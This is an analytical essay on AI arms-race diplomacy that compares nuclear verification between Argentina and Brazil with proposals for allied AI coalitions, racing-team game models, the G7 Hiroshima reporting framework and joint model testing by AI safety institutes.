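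Russia had complaints of its own, especially about American missile defences in Eastern Europe. Both countries also disliked a treaty that restricted them but left China free to build the same weapons. President Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would withdraw, and the treaty ended on August 2, 2019. Gassert and colleagues note that European allies formally backed the American charge, though without much conviction.

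In 1987, when the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty was signed, trust depended on how one Soviet leadership was expected to behave. Within five years both that leadership and the Soviet Union were gone. The treaty lasted another 27 years, partly because inspectors kept supplying new evidence about compliance for the first ten. After that, each government had to rely on its intelligence services and a worsening relationship with the other. In August 2025 Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound even by the voluntary moratorium on deploying the missiles covered by the treaty, which it had declared after the treaty ended.

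## Argentina and Brazil, two nuclear rivals that came to inspect each other

Argentine and Brazilian inspectors have been checking each other's nuclear plants since the early 1990s, longer than the 13 years that inspections under the INF Treaty lasted. Few people would have predicted this in the late 1970s, when generals ruled both countries and each army had plans for a war against the other. Both governments were also starting secret programmes to enrich uranium, a process that can produce fuel for power stations or for bombs. Neither had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, which let the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons while other members promised not to acquire any. Americas Quarterly's *The Long View* (2015) cites an American intelligence estimate from September 1982, which warned that if either country built a nuclear device, the other might rush to follow.

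Much of what historians know about why this did not happen comes from a conference in Rio de Janeiro in March 2012, where scholars questioned seven former officials about newly declassified documents. Mallea, Spektor and Wheeler (2015) published the transcript in *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation*. They warn that the officials tended to remember the process as smoother than it was. Both foreign ministries have a reason to describe it as a triumph, because its success helps them resist more intrusive inspection by outsiders.

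### The dam and the first nuclear accord

The two countries' main quarrel was over water. From 1967 Argentina objected to the Itaipu hydroelectric dam, which Brazil and Paraguay planned to build on the Paraná River, 17 kilometres upstream of the Argentine border. Officials tried several times in those years to draft a nuclear cooperation agreement. In 1974 Brazil's president, Ernesto Geisel, decided that nuclear talks would have to wait until the dam dispute was over.

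Geisel's successor, João Figueiredo, had lived in Buenos Aires as a teenager during his father's exile, and he wanted to settle the dispute within a year of taking office. In October 1979 Argentina accepted the dam, and Brazil accepted Argentina as a party to the agreement on the river's use. The following May, Figueiredo became the first Brazilian president to visit Argentina since 1935. He and General Jorge Videla signed the two countries' first nuclear accord, which concerned technical cooperation rather than inspections. Roberto Ornstein, who handled international affairs at Argentina's atomic energy commission, recalled that the accord never produced anything concrete.

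In 1977 Paul Findley, a Republican congressman from Illinois, proposed that Argentina and Brazil inspect each other and renounce nuclear explosives. Argentine officials were interested, but Brazil's foreign ministry rejected the idea at once.

### The Falklands War and the secret plants

Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in April 1982 and lost them in June. Brazil condemned the attack but supported Argentina's claim to the islands. Rubens Ricupero, then a senior Brazilian diplomat, recalled that Brazil grounded British bombers that landed on its territory to refuel. After Argentina's defeat, Brazil's embassy in London represented Argentine interests until 1990. Ricupero thought the episode did much to reduce old suspicions, particularly among the military. Oscar Camilión, a former Argentine ambassador to Brazil, doubted that many Argentines noticed how much Brazil had helped,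 because only a few professionals were following events closely.

In November 1983 Argentina announced that it had enriched uranium at Pilcaniyeu, a secret plant in Patagonia. It had informed Brazil's president, João Figueiredo, by letter beforehand, and he replied with congratulations. A Brazilian newspaper reported that Argentina could now build a bomb. Brazilian officials were calmer, because a diplomat at their embassy had studied Pilcaniyeu's electricity supply and concluded that it could not power large-scale enrichment. Brazil nevertheless put more effort into its own secret programme, so the two countries competed to some extent over the technology, even though neither government seems to have expected an attack.

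### From Foz do Iguaçu to mutual inspection

Argentina returned to civilian rule in December 1983 under Raúl Alfonsín, and Brazil followed in March 1985 under José Sarney. That year Alfonsín proposed mutual inspections, but Sarney's government turned him down. Luiz Augusto de Castro Neves, who then worked on Brazil's National Security Council, explained that several agencies were fighting for control of the nuclear programme and feared that their rivals at home would use inspections against them.

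Relations between Argentina and Brazil were tense in late 1985. In September a Brazilian newspaper quoted an army general, Leônidas Gonçalves, as favouring building nuclear weapons, and Argentina's ambassador asked for an explanation. In October Argentine officials reported that Brazilian military aircraft had twice left their routes to fly over Pilcaniyeu. Alfonsín first met Sarney that November at Foz do Iguaçu, near the Itaipu dam, and offered on the spot to visit the dam with him. The two presidents declared that their nuclear programmes were purely peaceful. Argentina wanted the declaration to mention mutual inspections, but Brazil would agree only to a working group.

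In August 1986 the newspaper *Folha de São Paulo* revealed that Brazil's air force had drilled deep shafts at Cachimbo, in the Amazon region, apparently for nuclear tests. Brazil told Argentina the shafts were for nuclear waste, and Alfonsín's government chose not to press the matter. This restraint protected the talks, but Argentina had accepted an explanation it could not check. Four years later Brazil's science minister disclosed that the armed forces had given the president a 50-page plan for a nuclear weapons programme.

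The visits to sensitive plants began in July 1987, when Alfonsín showed Sarney around Pilcaniyeu. Adolfo Saracho, then Argentina's chief nuclear diplomat, said the government hoped Brazil would reciprocate but did not make this a condition. Argentina was also urging the superpowers to disarm and needed to set an example. That September, before announcing that Brazil too could enrich uranium, Sarney sent Ricupero to tell Alfonsín in person. Alfonsín toured Brazil's Aramar enrichment plant in April 1988, and in November Sarney visited an Argentine plant designed to extract plutonium from used fuel.

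The presidents' visits to each other's nuclear plants were a credible signal because they made later secrecy harder, even though a tour cannot show whether a plant will one day make material for bombs. Rex Nazareth, the head of Brazil's nuclear commission, advised Sarney against inviting Alfonsín because he feared that one visit would lead to demands for more openness. The exchange also came closer to Charles Osgood's plan for reducing tension than any between Washington and Moscow in the 1980s. Argentina took a step without a promise in return, and Brazil matched it.

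Brazil's progress in enrichment made the exchange easier. Ricupero compared the situation to a tied game and said this made it easier to persuade reluctant Brazilian officials to stop where they were. The Baruch Plan had failed partly because there was no such balance.

Presidents Carlos Menem of Argentina and Fernando Collor of Brazil signed the inspection agreements. In November 1990 they announced a common system for tracking nuclear material. On July 18, 1991, their governments signed a treaty creating the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). That December the two countries and ABACC signed a further agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes worldwide. The agreement took effect in March 1994. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

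### How ABACC works

Marzo (2025), an ABACC official, explains that Argentines and Brazilians inspect plants in each other's countries. Each country appoints about 50 inspectors, who work for ABACC when it needs them rather than as permanent staff. According to ABACC's *Annual Report 2016* (2017), its permanent secretariat has six professionals from each country, and its head alternates each year between an Argentine and a Brazilian. A commission with two members from each country sits above the secretariat.

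Every plant declares what nuclear material it holds, receives and sends out, and inspectors compare these records with what they find. *Three Decades of ABACC* (Gonzalez, de Araujo and colleagues, 2024) describes their methods. Inspectors count and weigh items, measure radiation from a sample of them, and send small amounts of material to laboratories. Seals and cameras help show whether anyone has moved material between visits. Inspectors visit a plant more often if it holds more material or if its material would take less time to turn into a weapon.

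In 2023 ABACC carried out about 167 inspections and visits at 76 facilities. Its inspectors took 741 radiation and similar measurements, weighed 179 items, and applied or replaced 862 seals. For 2025 it reported 119 inspections at 75 facilities, which together held 4,780 "significant quantities" of nuclear material. One significant quantity is roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make a bomb.

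Counting material helps protect industrial secrets, because an inspector can weigh what enters and leaves a plant, or check that a seal is unbroken, without learning how to copy the machinery. But operators must also describe each plant's design and let inspectors verify the description, so the protection is only partial. A manual for each plant specifies which checks apply there.

If the figures do not match, the inspectors record the discrepancy and ABACC's permanent staff follow it up immediately. If they cannot resolve it, it may count as an anomaly, which the secretariat reports to the commission. The commission then informs the country concerned. If the commission finds that a country has broken the treaty, it informs both governments, and that country must correct the breach, though ABACC cannot force it to. The IAEA also takes its own measurements in both countries and reaches its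 own conclusions, which reassures other states that the two neighbours are not hiding each other's violations.

### Why they cooperated

Military rulers in Argentina and Brazil settled the dam dispute and signed the first nuclear accord, and Alfonsín was pressing for inspections years before Menem and Collor agreed to them. This evidence from the Rio conference contradicts much of the usual account, in which two nuclear rivals became partners once democracy replaced military rule. The conference also challenged the idea that the two had been nuclear rivals, and University of Birmingham's *Workshop on The Origins of Argentina Brazil Nuclear Cooperation* (2012) concludes that their political rivalry never became a nuclear one. At an earlier workshop, in 1996, nobody had disputed that the Cachimbo shafts caused serious alarm, but the Argentine officials in Rio remembered being more puzzled than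 afraid.

Democracy still mattered to the later steps. Ornstein argued that Argentina's military rulers felt they lacked the legitimacy to make historic commitments, citing a river negotiation with Uruguay that they had left for a civilian government to finish. Brazil's 1988 constitution limited nuclear activity to peaceful purposes.

Pressure from the United States had mixed effects. When Washington cut off the enriched uranium that Argentina needed for a reactor it was building in Peru, Argentina decided to make its own. A 1978 American law also restricted nuclear exports to countries outside the NPT, which encouraged both Argentina and Brazil to do more of their nuclear work in secret. But American diplomats supported mutual inspections, and the United States helped train the two countries' experts. Menem's government wanted better relations with Washington, and Ornstein recalled that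 its chief negotiator pushed very hard for the agreement with the IAEA.

Both countries resented the NPT as a device for keeping poorer states out of the nuclear industry. This resentment best explains why they inspected each other instead of joining the treaty, since mutual inspection could reassure the world without making them accept rules they thought unfair. Their shared grievance also gave their diplomats years of practice working together against the same opponents.

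Lack of money is a weaker explanation. Debt and inflation made an expensive competition unattractive, but a government can cut its nuclear budget without letting foreigners inspect what remains. Lack of money also damaged the cooperation. The two countries never found the funds for an advanced reactor they planned to develop together, and their experts sometimes met in border towns because they could not afford international travel.

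Mallea and colleagues strongly emphasize trust between leaders, especially Alfonsín and Sarney, unsurprisingly, since one of the editors, Nicholas Wheeler, set up the research to study trust. The two presidents did not share a language and spoke only occasionally, though Ricupero insisted that their friendship was sincere. By Ornstein's account, Menem and Collor had no such friendship, yet they signed the agreements that created ABACC. Personal trust probably helped Alfonsín and Sarney to open their plants, but by 1990 the process no longer depended on it.

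### Limits of the comparison with AI

Argentina and Brazil had an easier problem than most rivals. Neither had a nuclear weapon or could enrich uranium on an industrial scale, so cheating would have taken years to yield much advantage. In the assurance game, this means that L, the loss from being exploited, was small. If L were a quarter of G, the gain from matching the other side's restraint, each state would need to be only 20 percent confident that the other would hold back in order to do the same. Argentina also had more pressing enemies in Chile and Britain.

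Some people in both countries wanted the bomb. Some Argentine officers discussed its usefulness after the Falklands defeat. Spektor (2015) recounts in *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina* that Brazilian supporters of a weapons programme lost influence to the navy, which wanted nuclear-powered submarines and argued against weapons. If supporters of the bomb had prevailed in either country, the visits might never have taken place. ABACC is therefore better evidence that inspection can keep a mild rivalry from becoming an arms race than that it can stop one already under way. The United States and China also lack the kind of shared grievance against stronger powers that brought Argentina and Brazil together.

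Uranium is also much easier to measure than AI, because computations leave no physical traces, as AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* points out. Nuclear inspectors can time their visits according to how long a state would need to produce enough material for a bomb, but AI progress is too unpredictable for a similarly reliable estimate.

Perhaps for these reasons, ABACC appears to have had little influence on proposals for inspecting AI. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) studied 99 verification arrangements in 33 treaties. They found that states usually inspect each other directly under two-party treaties, whereas treaties with more members rely much more on international inspectors. They consider two-country inspections insufficient for AI and recommend a new global agency, modelled partly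 on the body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. Staffing it would be hard, since international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year and senior AI engineers may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

Their main argument against direct inspection is that many countries could not coordinate hundreds of mutual visits. That argument would not apply to an agreement between only the United States and China. An agency staffed equally by both countries, with an outside body checking its findings, might work better there than a global inspectorate if the two governments could agree on what its inspectors should measure.

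## Proposals for an AI alliance of democracies

Most plans for AI diplomacy start with the United States and its allies and leave the rival until later, whereas Argentina and Brazil built trust directly with each other. *Agile Alliances* (Imbrie, Fedasiuk et al., 2020), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sets out one of the most detailed of these plans. It proposes that the allies offer a "democratic way of AI" as an alternative to the surveillance and censorship technology that China and Russia were exporting. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) likewise concluded that the United States could not counter its authoritarian rivals' technological ambitions alone.

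### The CSET plan

The plan has three parts, "defend", "network" and "project", which between them contain ten initiatives.

"Defend" is mainly about keeping technology from China. Many of the ways know-how leaves a country are legal, such as research grants and study abroad, so the allies would pool their data on transfers and standardise their visa checks. They might also let AI researchers move freely between countries that accepted common rules against industrial espionage, much as Europeans move within the Schengen Area. Governments would coordinate how they screen foreign investment too, because a buyer that one country turns away can look for a similar company in another.

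The last defensive initiative concerns chips. At the time, China was importing more than $260 billion worth a year, about one and a half times what it spent on foreign oil. Firms from the United States, Taiwan and South Korea owned all the plants that made leading-edge AI chips at scale, and Japan and the Netherlands made the most complex machines those plants needed. Imbrie and colleagues proposed that the allies restrict China's access to the machines, so that it would have to keep buying chips from abroad, and then agree on the terms of sale. Pax Silica, a supply-chain bloc formed in 2025, has some of the same aims.

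"Network" proposes five kinds of joint work. Governments would share non-sensitive data, such as weather records and disease statistics. They would fund methods of training AI on personal data without exposing anyone's identity. Their armed forces would test AI systems against the same benchmarks and make sure their software worked together. Science agencies would coordinate their calls for research, including research on how to verify complex control systems. Exchange programmes would let researchers move between countries. The United States and its allies accounted for nearly two-thirds of the world's research and development spending.

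The two initiatives under "project" are aimed at the rest of the world. The first would set international standards for testing AI and certifying the companies that make it, which might eventually lead to a common market that other countries would want to join. The second would provide money and expertise for digital networks in developing countries, many of which buy Chinese equipment because it is cheaper.

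Most of the plan is a strategy for competing, and none of its ten initiatives involves approaching China. Imbrie and colleagues' ideas for doing so come in an earlier discussion of the trade-off between safety and speed, where they warn that countries could rush to deploy unsafe systems. They suggest that American, Chinese and European experts define shared concepts of reliability, that the countries jointly summarise one another's safety research, and that unofficial talks take up specific problems. The plan would produce some things that a later negotiation could use, such as common tests, but it contains no account of how the allies would get from there to a negotiation.

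Imbrie and colleagues also recognise that depending on a partner is risky. They cite SWIFT, the messaging network banks use to arrange international payments. After the United States used it to strengthen sanctions on Iran, China began to explore alternatives. Restrictions on chip-making machines give China a similar reason to build its own, and an ally that relies on American AI may also conclude that it needs alternatives.

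### How CSET chose the partners

CSET considered 38 countries and jurisdictions that had a defence arrangement with the United States and had published or promised an AI strategy. Imbrie and colleagues count 84 metrics in their comparison, although CSET's short summary gives the number as 34. Some metrics measure capability, meaning the data, algorithms, talent and computing power a country could contribute. Others measure compatibility with American interests and values. CSET chose 5 to 15 metrics for each initiative and called the six countries with the highest average scores the "optimal partners" for that initiative. Japan and Britain are on nine of the ten lists, and Germany is on eight.

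The metrics are uneven. Those for the initiative on technology transfer include the number of Chinese students in a country (128,498 in Australia) and the number of Chinese professional associations (46 in Germany), so a country scores well partly because it is more exposed to technology transfer. Imbrie and colleagues call these measures crude, since few Chinese students willingly take part in espionage. For privacy, they counted how often the word "privacy" appears in each national AI strategy, and Britain and India both scored zero. For standards, they treated a ban on the Chinese telecoms company Huawei as a sign of willingness to work with Washington.

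Metrics like these can identify countries that are useful to the United States and tend to agree with it, but they are a poor measure of the kind of trust that matters for restraint. A country could score highly on all of them and still conceal an accident at one of its laboratories or refuse to let an ally inspect a data centre.

### What allied officials thought

The project's best-known finding is that 80 percent of surveyed officials said their country considered the United States a reliable partner on AI. CSET ran the survey online in October and November 2019 and invited 60 officials from 27 countries and the European Union. Only 15 completed it, from 11 countries and the EU, so the 80 percent represents 12 people. CSET did not choose the officials at random, and even a random sample of 15 would have been consistent with a true figure anywhere from about 52 to 96 percent.

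It also matters who the 12 were. Three came from Chile and Colombia. The three officials with doubts represented the EU, Germany and France. They still regarded the United States as a like-minded ally but said recent exchanges had been less fruitful. A second French official answered favourably. Germany and France are among the countries the plan relies on most. Of the six partners for the chip initiative, only Japan and South Korea answered the survey. The Netherlands, whose machines are essential to the initiative, did not.

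The officials rated the American commitment to responsible AI at 7.3 out of 10, slightly below their own countries' 7.9 and far above China's 3.8. All of them were very or extremely interested in cooperating on norms and standards. But when CSET asked about obstacles to cooperation, some named the American desire to "win" against China, and several mentioned industrial competition with the United States. An alliance meant to beat China may therefore be harder to form than one meant to set standards.

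Newer evidence on allied governments' opinions is mostly qualitative and less favourable. Kennedy (2025), in *AI Diplomacy in a Divided World*, complained that American rules then gave only 18 countries unrestricted access to advanced chips, leaving out India, Israel and many NATO members. Scott and Pan (2026), in *Allies and partners*, report that allies remain sceptical of American intentions and fear that Washington could use a "kill switch" on their AI systems to force a diplomatic concession. They recommend "allied AI stacks", in which partners supply some of the chips, models and other components, so that each side depends on the other. Their brief came out on June 1, 2026, and an American order cut allies off from American models the same month. The 80 percent figure is no longer a reliable measure of allied opinion.

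### The entente strategy

The CSET plan leaves open how competition with China would end. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed an answer in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He called it an "entente" strategy, a name that RAND, an American research organisation, also uses.

In Amodei's proposal, a coalition of democracies would secure its own supply of chips, develop AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and the equipment for making them. It would use its lead to achieve military superiority, and would offer a share of AI's benefits to a growing number of countries in return for their support. As more countries joined, the coalition's adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off giving up the contest and accepting the benefits than fighting a stronger opponent. Amodei hoped the result might be an "eternal 1991", with democracies in the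 position they enjoyed when the Soviet Union fell.

Amodei compared the offer of benefits to Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to spread the peaceful uses of nuclear technology. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) is modeled on the same proposal. It calls for the United States and its democratic allies to lead in AI and use their position to promote global security.

An allied lead makes restraint easier for the allies but harder for their rival, and the entente strategy is an extreme case. Once China had given up competing, it could not make the democracies keep their side of the bargain. It would also have surrendered its position to a group with overwhelming military power and a declared aim of promoting democracy, which is itself a threat to the Chinese Communist Party. The Baruch Plan had a similar defect.

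In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei gives a fuller version of the proposal. He writes that a country three years behind in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Members of the coalition would trade chips freely among themselves, deny them to adversaries, defend one another against AI-enabled attacks, and renounce AI-powered repression at home. They would also coordinate their rules on the most serious risks, and Amodei now wants those rules to let governments block a dangerous model after independent testing. The coalition would start with democracies but admit any country that met its standards, ideally including the whole world.

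Open membership makes this version less threatening than the first, because China could in principle apply. But the condition about repression would require the Communist Party to change how it governs, so Beijing would probably regard the coalition as closed and fear its growth, as Russia feared NATO's.

Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, argues that such a group would lack both verification and legitimacy, because it could not inspect the countries where much of the danger might arise and would expect others to follow rules they had no part in writing. Ryan prefers the nuclear precedent, in which the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA included rivals as well as friends. That precedent is more mixed than he allows. Argentina and Brazil resented the treaty and stayed outside it for decades, and wide membership did not stop Soviet cheating on biological weapons.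 Ryan acknowledges that inspection can be hard to agree on, since negotiations to add it to the biological weapons treaty collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. His point about verification is still strong, because a coalition can test its own members' models thoroughly without learning what is happening in a Chinese data centre. Other proposals would have a coalition of middle powers restrain both the United States and China.

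### Tegmark's objection

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who leads an AI safety research group, objects to the race itself, whoever is in the coalition. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), he argues that if the West pursues an entente, China will almost certainly respond in kind, and both will cut corners on safety. The winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser, but Tegmark calls this one a "suicide race" that both sides lose if either finishes, because he expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive before anyone knows how to control it.

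In the assurance game, Tegmark's claim means that L, the loss from showing restraint while a rival races, is zero. If whoever finishes first loses control of the AI, it makes no difference to a state which of them finishes first. The threshold of trust is then also zero, so a state should hold back even if it does not trust its rival at all.

Tegmark instead proposes that each country adopt AI safety standards out of self-interest, as it already does for medicines and aircraft, without a prior international agreement. The standards would allow any "tool AI", meaning AI that people can control, but would not allow AGI until its developers could give a quantitative guarantee of safety, like the limits on failure that regulators set for jet engines. The United States and China would harmonise their standards only after each had adopted its own, and would then press other countries to follow.

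The plan works only if both governments believe that winning the race to AGI would be suicidal. A government that sees a 10 percent chance of losing control, and otherwise expects the winner to dominate the world, still has a great deal to lose by coming second. Readers of Tegmark's essay argued that someone who considers permanent dictatorship much more likely than a loss of control will accept a greater risk of losing control to avoid dictatorship. Tegmark replied that it would still be reckless to build AGI without a convincing plan for controlling it, and that both countries could build powerful tools and go on deterring each other. Other readers thought that a laboratory might be able to build AGI in isolation and test it safely before release, in which case finishing first would not be suicidal.

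Tegmark defines tool AI as AI that people can control, so his proposal to allow it and ban the rest comes close to a proposal to build AI safely. It also leaves open how a regulator would tell which systems are controllable. A controllable system might help someone build an uncontrollable one, and Tegmark accepted that the standards would have to restrict controllable systems that could do this.

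Anthropic's *2028* (2026) accepts that a close race would put pressure on companies to release models without proper precautions and make governments reluctant to regulate. It argues for a bigger lead, which the United States and its allies could extend to 12 to 24 months by tightening export controls and stopping Chinese companies from copying American models. Anthropic expects safety talks with China to go best with that lead in place. The paper adds that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In an American government test, one DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for evading safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models.

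Those figures are a reason to worry about a Chinese victory, but not evidence that American companies would use a lead to work on safety, especially since several of them also compete with one another. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in policies that hold back its Chinese competitors. Tegmark noted that industries often find self-serving arguments against regulation, though Amodei's later call for binding rules on companies like his own weakens the suspicion that Anthropic is doing this.

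### A model of racing teams

Tegmark and Amodei disagree partly about whether a lead makes a race safer. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model in which the answer depends on three quantities.

Several teams are competing to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0.

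A team values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity. At e = 0 it does not mind who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe, successful AI as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness. When μ is small, a team can overtake almost any rival by taking fewer safety precautions.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when organisations knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. If n teams all choose the same safety level s, each wins with probability 1/n. Now suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε.

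- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s − s(1 − e) = se, so the gain is εse/μ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now riskier by ε, so the loss is ε/n.

In equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing its own choice, the gain and the loss are equal. This gives s = μ/(en), or s = 1 if μ is at least en. The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en) when μ is less than en, and zero otherwise.

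With μ = 1 and maximum enmity, the risk is 1 − 1/2, or 50 percent, for two teams and 1 − 1/5, or 80 percent, for five. If enmity falls to 0.5, the risk drops to zero for two teams and to 60 percent for five.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give the following risks of disaster when μ = 1.

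| | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, enmity 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **Five teams, enmity 1** | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| **Two teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| **Five teams, enmity 0.5** | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The probabilities are unreliable because nobody knows μ. If μ were 2 instead of 1, two teams at maximum enmity would run no risk in the first column. The comparisons between rows and columns are more useful.

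### Why information can raise the risk

In every row, the risk is lowest when the teams know nothing about their capabilities. When they all know each other's capabilities, the outcome depends on the gap Δ between the first team and the second. The second team can always win by cutting its safety to Δ below the leader's level, s. It can expect s − Δ if it does this and s(1 − e) if it lets the leader win. It is therefore willing to stay behind only if the leader's safety is no higher than Δ/e, so the leader chooses that level. When capabilities are random, the gap is often small, and the leader must then keep its safety low. Teams that know only their own capability reduce their safety when that capability is low.

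In this model, a close race is more dangerous when teams know how close it is, which is in tension with Sarah Kreps's suggestion that visible progress might be safer than secrecy. However, this result concerns only information about capability. The model gives teams no way to show one another their precautions, which is the information a mutual agreement would need. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can make trust harder to build. The lesson for allies may be to share tests for dangerous behaviour and accident reports more readily than rankings of whose model is ahead.

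### What the model implies for an alliance

The model supports part of Anthropic's argument for a lead. If everyone knows the teams' positions, the leader's safety is Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team and e is the second team's enmity. A bigger lead therefore allows more precautions, but enmity matters just as much. The second team's enmity is the relevant one because the leader has to keep that team from taking reckless risks to win.

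If the democracies lead China by 0.4 and China's enmity is 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.8 and the risk of disaster is 20 percent. An entente could widen the lead to 0.6 by denying China chips, but also raise enmity to 1 by convincing Beijing that a democratic victory would be as bad as a catastrophe. The safety level would then fall to 0.6 and the risk would double to 40 percent, despite the larger lead. If the coalition widened the lead to 0.6 but kept China's enmity at 0.5, the leader would be completely safe.

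The offer of shared benefits is therefore an important part of Amodei's strategy. If China believes the offer, that reduces the hostility that makes a lead dangerous. Export controls and military superiority widen the lead but make the offer harder to believe.

Merging allied projects can likewise raise the risk if it increases enmity between the remaining teams. When nobody knows anyone's capability, the risk depends on the number of teams multiplied by their enmity. Reducing five teams to two at maximum enmity cuts the risk from 80 to 50 percent. But if three teams with an enmity of 0.5 become two hostile blocs with an enmity of 1, the risk rises from 33 to 50 percent. A merger helps only if enmity grows by a smaller factor than the number of teams shrinks. Armstrong and colleagues also found that extra teams can make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters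 much more than risk-taking, because the winner is then more likely to be able to win without cutting corners.

### Where states differ from the teams

Several of the model's assumptions fit states badly. It assumes a finish line and a single winner, but AI competition may have neither. It gives every team the same enmity towards every other, although Britain would presumably mind an American success much less than a Chinese one. It allows only the winner's AI to cause a disaster, although an AI from a developer in third place might also cause one. Enmity is also capped at 1, which excludes governments that would prefer a catastrophe to their rival's victory.

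The model assumes that precautions always slow a team down. In *AI Arms Race*, an online discussion in which Armstrong took part, one participant objected that an AI system has to be safe in some respects to be useful, and suggested adding a government regulator to the model. Tegmark would object for the opposite reason. The model lets any team achieve complete safety if it goes slowly enough, but he doubts that anyone yet knows how to make AGI safe at any speed. If he is right, a lead is worth much less than the formula implies, because the leader has no reliable way to use the extra time to make AGI safe.

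The teams in the model also cannot make agreements, inspect one another or punish cheating later. States can do all three, which is a reason to think the model overstates the danger of a race between them. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that friendlier teams might agree to depart from the equilibrium, but they do not model how.

Finally, companies rather than states build most frontier models. A treaty between the United States, Britain and Japan would leave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google competing as before, and few other allies have a frontier project to merge. An alliance could discourage new national projects, but the United States would have to restrain or combine its own companies to reduce the number of teams already racing.

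## Joint reporting and joint testing of AI among allies

CSET's 2020 plan called on the United States and its allies to agree on common standards and tests for AI, and they have since started on both. Through the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 group of large democracies began in 2023, companies publish reports on how they manage AI risks. A network of government institutes has also tested AI models together since late 2024. Neither arrangement limits what anyone may build, but any agreement that did would need honest information from companies and test results that both sides accepted.

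### The Hiroshima AI Process

Japan started the Hiroshima AI Process during its G7 presidency in 2023, and the G7 adopted a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI that year. The code asks developers to look for risks before and after release, publish what their systems can and cannot do, and protect their models from theft. In 2024 the G7 asked the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, to find a way to monitor who was applying the code, according to the Italian G7 Presidency's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024). In response, the OECD opened a public questionnaire, the *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, on February 7, 2025.

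By the end of November 2026 the OECD had published 60 reports from about 44 organisations, 25 of them in 2025 and 35 in 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft reported in both years. Ten of the 2026 reports came from France, eight from Japan and seven from the United States. No Chinese organisation has filed a report.

The OECD (2025) analysed the first 20 reports and found that many organisations were using adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and AI tools that help them understand a model's behaviour. The reports also cover governance, safety research and ways of marking AI-generated content. Organisations differed both in the risks that worried them and in how they identified risks.

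The OECD publishes companies' answers in full without checking them, and it does not certify the companies it lists. A report is therefore weak evidence of restraint, since a careless company can describe its safeguards as easily as a careful one. But it puts the company's claims on record, and a former employee or an outside tester might later contradict them.

In May 2026, the OECD (2026) launched a simpler version of the framework, meant mainly to attract small and medium-sized firms. It has separate questions for companies that build models and companies that only use them, and it adds questions about newer technology such as AI agents. More than 50 organisations pledged to use it, including Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI, though neither had filed a 2026 report by the end of November. Organisations that had filed by then included a preparatory school in South Korea and the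 company that runs the Paris metro. Wider participation may spread good habits, but it adds little information about the few companies whose competition worries governments.

G7 ministers welcomed the new version, and France, which held the presidency, was to begin discussions with the OECD and members of the testing network (Digital Watch's *G7 digital and technology ministers agree on priorities on AI*). At their June summit in Evian, the G7 leaders asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to study how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs (The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*). The digital ministers met again online on October 20. Their chair's statement on AI security raised the possibility of a high-level expert group (Kanehiro Akinai, 2026), but the code remained voluntary.

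### The testing network and its first exercise

Nine countries and the European Union founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The countries were Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The *Mission statement* (2024) lists research and testing among the network's four priorities.

The first joint exercise took place in the weeks before the launch. The American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model from the American company Meta that anyone could download. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) used public tests that it knew were probably too easy, because it wanted to learn how to test jointly more than it wanted to learn about Llama. One test consisted of school maths problems, and another of questions about short texts, including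 some questions with no answer. The second test used an F1 score, which rises when a reply contains more of the right words and fewer wrong ones.

| Institute | Maths, first result | Maths, after correction | Reading (F1 score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | 96.4% | 96.4% | 82.7% |
| **Britain** | 94.8% | 94.8% | 73.3% |
| **Singapore** | 89.9% | 96.2% | 77.5% |

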